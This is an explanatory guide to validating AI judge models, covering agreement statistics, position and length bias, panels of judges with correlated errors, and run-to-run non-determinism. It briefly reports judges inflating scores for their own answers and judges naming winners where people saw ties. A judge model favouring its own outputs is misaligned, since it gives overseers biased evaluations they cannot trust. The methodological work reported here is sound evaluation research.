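Suppose the judge and a human reviewer each pass 80% of 200 replies and agree on 85%. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the replies and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53, which is about half of the possible improvement over chance.

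| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 145 | 15 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 25 |

If the human verdicts are correct, the judge made 15 false accepts among 40 bad replies (37.5%) and 15 false rejects among 160 good ones (9.4%). The 85% agreement rate combines both groups, so it doesn't show how much more often the judge erred on bad replies.

Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are good. If the same judge kept both error rates on a set in which 95% of replies were good, its agreement with the human would rise to 89% while its kappa fell to 0.32. The team should report the two error rates beside kappa, and be careful when comparing kappas from sets with different shares of good replies.

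### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements over 118 runs. The models were released between April 2024 and March 2026, and all used the same comparison prompt at temperature zero. The study suppressed built-in reasoning in models that had it, so the results may not apply to those models with reasoning switched on.

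| Benchmark | Items | What the labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which chat answer experts preferred, or a tie | 0.788 to 0.851 | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.645 to 0.964 | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer was chosen over the other | 0.829 to 0.956 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Their headline result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. Their raw agreement leaves out every item that the human called a tie. Their explanation of kappa, by contrast, uses three labels (A, B and tie) and puts chance agreement at about one third. With that baseline, raw agreement of 0.85 would give

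κ = (0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.775

The reported kappa for such a judge is about 0.48, which the same formula gives when agreement is only about 0.65. The judges probably matched people on about 85% of the items with a human winner, but on only about 65% once the ties were included. In that case, about 20 points of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 come from adding the ties, and about 17 come from correcting for chance.

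Soumik's results support this reading. On a sample of 400 MT-Bench items with ties included, the best configuration agreed with the human labels 71.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549, a gap of 16 points between agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues' own average gap was only about 10 points on RewardBench, where every item has a winner. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, contrary to Norman and colleagues' suggestion that they raise it and so widen the gap on MT-Bench. Two raters who choose at random agree a third of the time with three equally common labels and half the time with two.

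Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but both figures should cover the same items. Agreement was low when ties were included, which suggests that the judges often named a winner where people saw none. A team comparing two similar versions of an assistant could mistake such verdicts for a real improvement.

#### Changes in rank

The best judge on one benchmark was often not the best on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest shift as 14), while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but their table ranks it fourth on RewardBench.

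Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. On MT-Bench, fifth and 16th place were only 0.033 apart in kappa, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. Llama's drop in rank reflected a larger change, as its kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283 while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875. Llama had matched people's preferences about as well as the leading judges did, but it was much worse at picking the correct answer. The refund team needs a judge that can do both, since a courteous reply can still misstate the policy.

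#### Repeatable but biased

Two judges gave almost the same verdicts on every run while favouring answers in one position. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha over three to five runs. They measured position bias by running each pair in both orders and taking the distance between 0.5 and the first answer's share of wins, so an unbiased judge scores 0 and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, and the highest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125, but it was one of the five judges that showed almost no position bias on Soumik's identical answers.

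A low position-bias score can hide order effects, because favoring the first answer on some items and the second on others cancels out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of just 0.020, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench items. Some of those changes were probably random variation between runs, since its repeatability was among the lowest. Most judges were more sensitive to order on harder questions. The average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although it fell to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

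#### The very small length bias

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they contrast with the large length effects found in studies from around 2023. They recommend that people validating judges with standard comparison prompts stop treating length as a main concern.

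Other experiments with some of the same judges make that advice look premature. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B had correlations of 0.010 and 0.002. Both were among Zarei and colleagues' four judges, whose average correlation on summaries was about 0.25 before the researchers controlled length. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' study but strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one benchmark for this measurement and caution against generalising from it. Their answers also differed in quality as well as length, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of length the way a padding test does. The refund team should run its own padding test.

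### When careful people disagree

All these comparisons with people assume that each item has one correct human label. But a reply to the customer with the broken gift might state the rule first and apologise briefly at the end. One careful reviewer may call it acceptable and another dismissive, and either might admit that the other label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating.

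The usual way to validate a judge is forced choice, in which each reviewer picks a single label. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting a response set instead, which contains every label the reviewer considers reasonable. Suppose a reviewer and a judge both find "acceptable" and "dismissive" reasonable for the broken-gift reply. If each has to pick one, the reviewer may choose "acceptable" and the judge "dismissive", which counts as a disagreement even though their response sets are identical. A second judge that never considers "dismissive" reasonable would match the reviewer's label and look better, but it would be the wrong judge for a shop that wants to catch every reply a customer could reasonably find dismissive.

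The study covered 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with eight commercial models as judges (nine according to the abstract). The researchers selected judges using various measures of agreement with people, then tested how well the selected judges decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had a given property. Judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one case, using a forced-choice measure led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have been the most accurate, and added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

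These losses depend on an assumption about which labels human raters would accept. The datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency. When the assumed human value was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% figure therefore shows how large the loss from forced choice could be under plausible conditions, and the loss would be much smaller for a team whose reviewers rarely see two reasonable labels.

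Guerdan and colleagues recommend first making the task more specific, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that is not possible, reviewers can give response sets, marking every label they consider reasonable. They do not need to do this for every item. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit. The refund team could settle many disputes by writing a rule about how much of an apology a reply needs. It could then ask reviewers for response sets on about 100 replies and check whether its preferred judge still performs best.

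## What a panel of judges adds

The refund team could add two more judges to the one it has and accept the majority verdict. If the judges have different weaknesses, two of them should usually outvote the third when it makes a mistake. How well this works depends mainly on how often the judges make the same mistake.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose a reply either deserves to pass or doesn't, and each of three judges gives the correct verdict with probability p. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

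p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If each judge is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of nine 98.0%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, extra judges lower the majority's accuracy. For example, the majority of three judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

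According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters are equally competent and better than chance, that each picks one of two options, and that they vote independently. Independence means that once the correct verdict is known, one judge's mistake gives no information about whether another judge also made one. Judges can violate this condition even without seeing each other's verdicts. If all three learned from similar text that a courteous tone marks good service, all three may pass the same courteous reply even though it gives the wrong deadline.

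Three judges that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, proves that the accuracy of a three-way majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p, the accuracy of a single judge, as the correlation between votes rises from 0 to 1. Under its model, if each judge is 80% accurate and the correlation between their votes is 0.39, the majority is 82.6% accurate, which is less than a third of the gain independent judges would provide.

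### Three small judges instead of a large one

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller judges from different developers instead of one large judge. They compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, then the usual judge. Human annotators decided whether each answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

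| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. Part of the gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. On another question set, each panel model received its most inflated score when it judged its own answers, and pooling the verdicts reduced the effect of this self-preference.

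### Voting rules

The voting rule determines which errors a panel reduces. The judge in the earlier kappa example passed 37.5% of bad replies and failed 9.4% of good ones. Three independent judges with those error rates would give these results:

| A reply passes if | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| One judge passes it (no panel) | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| At least two of three pass it | 31.6% | 2.5% |
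| All three pass it | 5.3% | 25.6% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false rejects. It barely reduces false accepts, because each judge is not much better than chance on bad replies. Requiring all judges to approve a reply reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses this unanimous rule for generated database queries, where accepting a faulty query is the more dangerous error, and checks the results by running the queries. The refund team might prefer the unanimous rule for replies that promise money. As the judges' errors become more correlated, the results of both rules get closer to those of a single judge.

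For numerical scores, a panel can take the mean or the median. Verga and colleagues averaged scores on a five-point scale because three judges often produced no clear majority. The median is less affected by one extreme score. *RoPoLL* (2026) describes cases where the software records a judge's malformed output as zero. If two judges give a reply 8 and the third is recorded as zero, the mean is 5.3 and the median is 8. The median doesn't help when most of the judges make the same error.

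Some systems let the judges debate before a final verdict. Laddha and colleagues found that no debating panel was better than its strongest member at deciding whether answers were correct. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) recorded gains of up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But their software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

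### Agreement on answers and on rankings

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For a larger panel, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were shuffled across items. Suppose three judges grade the refund team's 120 judged replies, agreeing on 90 and splitting two to one on 30. In each split, two of the three pairs of judges disagree, so Dₒ is 60 of 360 pairs, or 0.167. If 270 of the 360 verdicts are passes, two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 0.376, which is Dₑ. Alpha is then 1 − 0.167/0.376, or 0.56. Alpha can also be calculated when some verdicts are missing, and for numerical scores it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

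Like any measure of agreement, alpha doesn't detect mistakes that the judges share. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had two judges decide whether models refused requests to help with research misconduct. The judges' verdicts had a kappa of 0.942 with each other, but only 0.857 and 0.868 with the consensus of three people on a smaller sample. The lower figures are still good, since pairs of human annotators reached only 0.852 to 0.894. But using the judges' agreement with each other to estimate their agreement with people would have given too high a figure.

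Judges may also agree about which system is better but disagree about individual replies. Suppose one judge passes 88 of the old assistant's replies and 92 of the new one's, and a stricter judge passes 50 and 60. Both rank the new assistant first, but they disagree on at least 32 of its 120 replies.

Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Magis-Bench*, measured agreement on rankings. Four judges scored 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, using the official marking criteria. The researchers then calculated Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several rankings match:

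W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of systems, and S is the sum of squared differences between each system's total rank and the average total. W is 1 when all the judges give identical rankings. The panel's W was 0.984, and leaving out any one judge moved no system by more than two places.

Two features of the test made high agreement likely. Each model's score was an average over 74 questions, so many disagreements about single answers cancelled out. The models also differed widely in ability, with average scores from about 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10, which made them easy to rank. The judges agreed less about close competitors. GPT-5.1 ranked its own answers third, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them fourth, and the other two judges ranked them fifth. A release decision usually involves two similar versions, and a high W across a wide range of models is weak evidence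 that judges would agree on which of the two is better.

The judges also differed in leniency. The top model received 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro, so changing the panel could shift an average score even if the answers stayed the same. The refund team should therefore have the same judges grade both versions. Pires and colleagues did not compare the judges' scores with human marks.

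### The effective number of judges

With trusted labels, the team can measure how much the judges' errors overlap. It records each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculates the correlation between these records for every pair of judges. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of replies and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of replies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%.

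The effective number of judges expresses this overlap as a panel size. Let each of k judges have the same error variance σ², and let r be the mean correlation between pairs. The variance of the sum of their errors has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

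n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Three judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 are worth 3/1.78, or about 1.7 independent judges. Nine with r = 0.391 are worth 9/4.128, or 2.18. However many judges the team adds, the panel can't be worth more than 1/r independent judges, which is about 2.6 here. *RoPoLL* gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical correlation between language-model judges, which would put the limit between 1.4 and 3.3.

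The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Its result also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes when each verdict was scored as right or wrong. The same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels when they were scored on how closely the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion.

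### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges assessed 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label. A further test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

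| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

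To predict how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, Kohli sorted the items of each inference dataset into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed. Kohli then measured how often each judge confused one label with another in each group, and simulated panels whose members voted independently at those rates. On MNLI, the real panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than the simulated panel's. Using ten groups instead of three explained only 13.5% of that gap, so the main cause was not that some items were hard for all the judges, at least as measured by human disagreement.

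The judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on more than 99.9% of such items. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.546 and 0.577 on the three inference datasets, below the 0.667 that Kohli uses as a benchmark for adequate agreement. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that judges make different mistakes.

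Weighting the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone. On MNLI, accuracy weighting raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third scheme, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

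#### Objections to the study

Most of the inference items were ambiguous. Kohli drew equal numbers from low, medium and high levels of human disagreement, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. This could make judges look more alike than they would on clearer tasks, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on those 179 items.

The human majority is also a questionable reference for ambiguous items. All nine judges disagreed with the majority on 51 MNLI items, but on average 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of the shared "errors" were probably reasonable minority readings. The RewardBench replication is a useful check because its labels don't come from a vote of annotators, and its effective number was even lower, at 1.99. Neither kind of task is much like grading a long, open-ended reply, where judges might overlap more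 or less.

Kohli compares the panel with the best single judge, but a team without trusted labels would not know which judge that is. Qwen3 32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a past winner may not be the right choice for a new task. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a team that picked one at random would on average do 4.5 points worse than the panel.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 independent votes on the three inference datasets, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the pooled human answers. This removes any tendency for the same people to make the same mistakes across items, so real panels might score lower. Nine independent votes is still an unrealistic target, since even labels drawn independently for each item fell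 well short of it when people disagreed about the items.

The overlap persists with newer models. Li and colleagues tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three datasets, and the effective number was still about two.

### When a panel beats its best member

The tables in the 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues compare their panel with GPT-4 and with each panel member. Kohli incorrectly states that they compared it with the average judge, and uses this to reconcile the two studies' results. The panel beat its best member on two of the three question sets, but only by 0.014 and 0.004 in kappa, and lost by 0.006 on the third. The two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest, because in both, panels usually beat a typical member and ended up near or below the best one. The 2024 panel's clearest advantage was over GPT-4, which was not a member.

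Other studies found little or no reliable gain over the best single judge. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten three-judge panels from their top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, which cost a third as much to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested the median score of three or four judges on seven sets of ratings. The median did not reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of them.

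A larger panel outperformed every one of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judge configurations, which assessed whether product descriptions supported stated facts, such as a laptop stand's colour. Across 12,726 products in four languages, the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel can therefore still improve accuracy usefully when its effective number of independent votes is low.

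The researchers built their reference labels in a way that favoured the panel. When the panel's majority matched the label a generating program had assigned to a product, they accepted that label as correct without human review. This happened for 88.9% of products. An expert who checked 400 of these matches rejected 12, and after weighting, the researchers estimated that 2.37% of all matches were wrong, or about 2.1% of all products. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The best configuration would equal that only if it had been right on roughly three quarters of the mislabelled products, so the panel is probably still more accurate, but by less than reported.

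Asking the same model several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers on 419 deliberately difficult items, and formed panels from repeated samples of one model. The correlation between the samples' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight items. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation. Panels that mixed model families also fell short of the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

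### Choosing the members

Using different models adds more to a panel than using different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations of the same model and at 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Kohli's prompt changes had almost no effect on the effective number of judges, and asking judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94.

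However, judges from different developers can still make the same errors. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

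Picking the most accurate judges one by one may therefore produce a redundant panel. Li and colleagues started with the top five or seven judges on each of four datasets and replaced up to two of them. In every case they found a replacement that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and also made its errors more diverse. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Because they chose and tested these panels on the same items, the gains may shrink on new ones. The refund team could compare a few candidate panels on one set of trusted labels and test the best panel on another.

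### Split votes and unanimous votes

A panel can split its vote and still be reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that 20 independent judges, each 90% accurate, cast at least two votes on each side about 61% of the time, even though their majority is almost always right. But a narrow majority is weaker evidence than a wide one. With 14 judges that are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall and 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

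The table applies the model from *Unanimously Bullish* to three judges that are each 80% accurate.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52.0% of replies | 70.7% of replies |
| Correct when all three agree | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Correct when they split two to one | 80.0% | 63.2% |

Correlated errors make unanimous votes more common and less trustworthy. A unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 11 replies, rather than the once in 65 expected if the judges' errors were independent.

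Disagreement among the judges helps identify doubtful verdicts. On MNLI, 251 of the panel's 280 errors were among the 681 items with at least one dissenting judge. Having people check all of those items would mean reviewing two thirds of the dataset and would still miss the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the majority was right 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of the configurations agreed and 65.1% when fewer than half did, although the reference labels again favoured the panel.

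A split among the judges can also be a sign of an unclear criterion, such as how much of an apology a reply needs. But in Kohli's study, the correlation between panel disagreement and human disagreement was only 0.30, so a split alone does not show that people would find the item ambiguous.

Unanimous verdicts are more reliable on some tasks than on others. The expert in Scarinci and colleagues' study found no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts that also matched the program's label, whereas nearly one in ten unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study was wrong. The refund team can check its own panel by reading a random sample of replies that all the judges passed. If 5% of those replies are bad, reading 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reply.

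## Why repeated runs disagree and how many are needed

Suppose the broken-gift question passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday. Either the assistant wrote a different reply or the judge graded the same reply differently. The refund team has to find out which, because only the assistant's replies reach customers.

### Answering again and judging again

Variation in the assistant's replies is part of its behavior. A customer sees only one reply, so the evaluation should report how often that reply would be bad. If grading the same stored reply again gives a different verdict, the difference is measurement error, which the team should average out.

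Rerunning the whole test mixes variation in the assistant's replies with variation in the judge's grading. If the assistant writes a good reply 80% of the time and the judge grades any reply correctly 90% of the time, the question passes on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of full reruns. An assistant that writes a good reply 74% of the time would give the same result with a perfect judge. To tell these cases apart, the team can generate several replies to each question and have the judge grade each reply several times. If the verdicts on each reply agree but differ from one reply to the next, the variation comes from the assistant.

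*The Instability of Safety* (2025) had four small models answer the same 876 prompts repeatedly, with different random seeds and temperatures, to test whether they consistently refused harmful requests. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B's decision flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A judge model graded each new reply, so some of those flips may have come from the judge rather than from Llama.

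### Random word choice

A language model gives each possible next token a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict and, at temperature T = 1, "pass" has a probability of 0.6 and "fail" 0.4. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "pass" to 0.69, and lowering T to 0.1 raises it to 0.98. At T = 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so a random choice early in the reasoning can also change the verdict.

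Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the replies' known levels stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. But those levels were widely spaced, and the same noise would distort a comparison of two similar assistants more.

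Greedy decoding also discards information about the less likely scores. Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of giving each of two replies a 4, and otherwise gives the first a 2 and the second a 5. Greedy decoding scores both replies 4, but their average scores are 3.1 and 4.45. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that taking the average consistently worked better than taking the most likely verdict. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges matched human preferences better with sampling than with greedy decoding. A team that can run the judge several times may therefore do better to sample and average than to take a single verdict at temperature zero.

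### Settings that never reach the model

Sometimes a judge samples at random because the software calling it doesn't set a temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, test software that implements the safety evaluation guides of Japan's AI Safety Institute and was released as open source in September 2025 (AISI Japan, 2026). Aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Some items near the pass mark switched between pass and fail across identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs. A single run would not have revealed this.

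Setting the temperature to zero reduced disagreement between runs but did not eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers and three model tiers. Even when the settings allowed only the most likely token, one or two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict. Those items were close to the pass mark, so the proportion does not apply to a whole test set. Anthropic has since deprecated the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so judges that run on those models cannot use this remedy.

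A team can also request a temperature of zero and not get it. Engineers at Coveo, a search company, traced inconsistent results to a line of code intended to use the requested temperature, or the default if none was given. Python treats the number 0 as false, so the code discarded the zero and the provider used its default of 0.7. The engineers found the fault by inspecting the request that left their system. The refund team should do the same, because its configuration file would show only the value the team meant to send.

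### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the differences are smaller.

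Providers process requests from many customers together in batches. Common software groups the additions behind a token's score differently depending on the size of the batch, so the score depends slightly on how busy the service is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output identical. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task. They could only speculate that batching was the cause, because customers cannot see how a provider groups requests.

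More recent judges vary too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, from 0 to 10 in half points. Each judge scored every answer three times at temperature zero, with a different seed each time.

| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across seeds | Average standard deviation of an answer's scores |
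|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

Even the lowest alpha is high, but GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, enough to move a borderline candidate across a pass mark. Fifteen answers are too few to establish a general ranking of the three judges.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found a different pattern when it had five models score a company chatbot's answers ten times at temperatures 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature made the GPT models' scores more consistent and removed nearly all the variation from Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0. The two studies used different models and tasks, so knowing who developed a judge doesn't reliably predict how repeatable its scores will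 be.

Small variations between runs matter when systems have similar scores. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran the judge, GPT-4o mini, ten times on 200 items per task at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. These intervals are narrow, but they are about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking, so rerunning the judge could swap them.

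### Identical requests, different rankings

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to test whether a model could predict from part of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and thresholds in advance, and required the judge to pass repeatability tests before they used it. The judge failed these tests, so they investigated why instead.

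In the first test, the judge read parts of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each would end correctly. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the test in the same session, the estimates moved by a median of only 0.0067, but the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, far below the required 0.90. The estimates for the four solutions were so close that a tiny change could reorder them. The smallest gap between neighbouring estimates had a median of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little difference in correctness for the rankings to reflect.

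In the second test, Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten solutions. They sent 100 requests and repeated them byte for byte the next day. The full ranking was the same for 78 of them, short of the required 99. The top choice was the same for 95, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. If the refund team only needs to know which reply is best, the 78% figure understates the judge's consistency.

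To test whether the overnight gap had caused the disagreement, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight made no measurable difference. They then tested models from four providers (DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen) and found that median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

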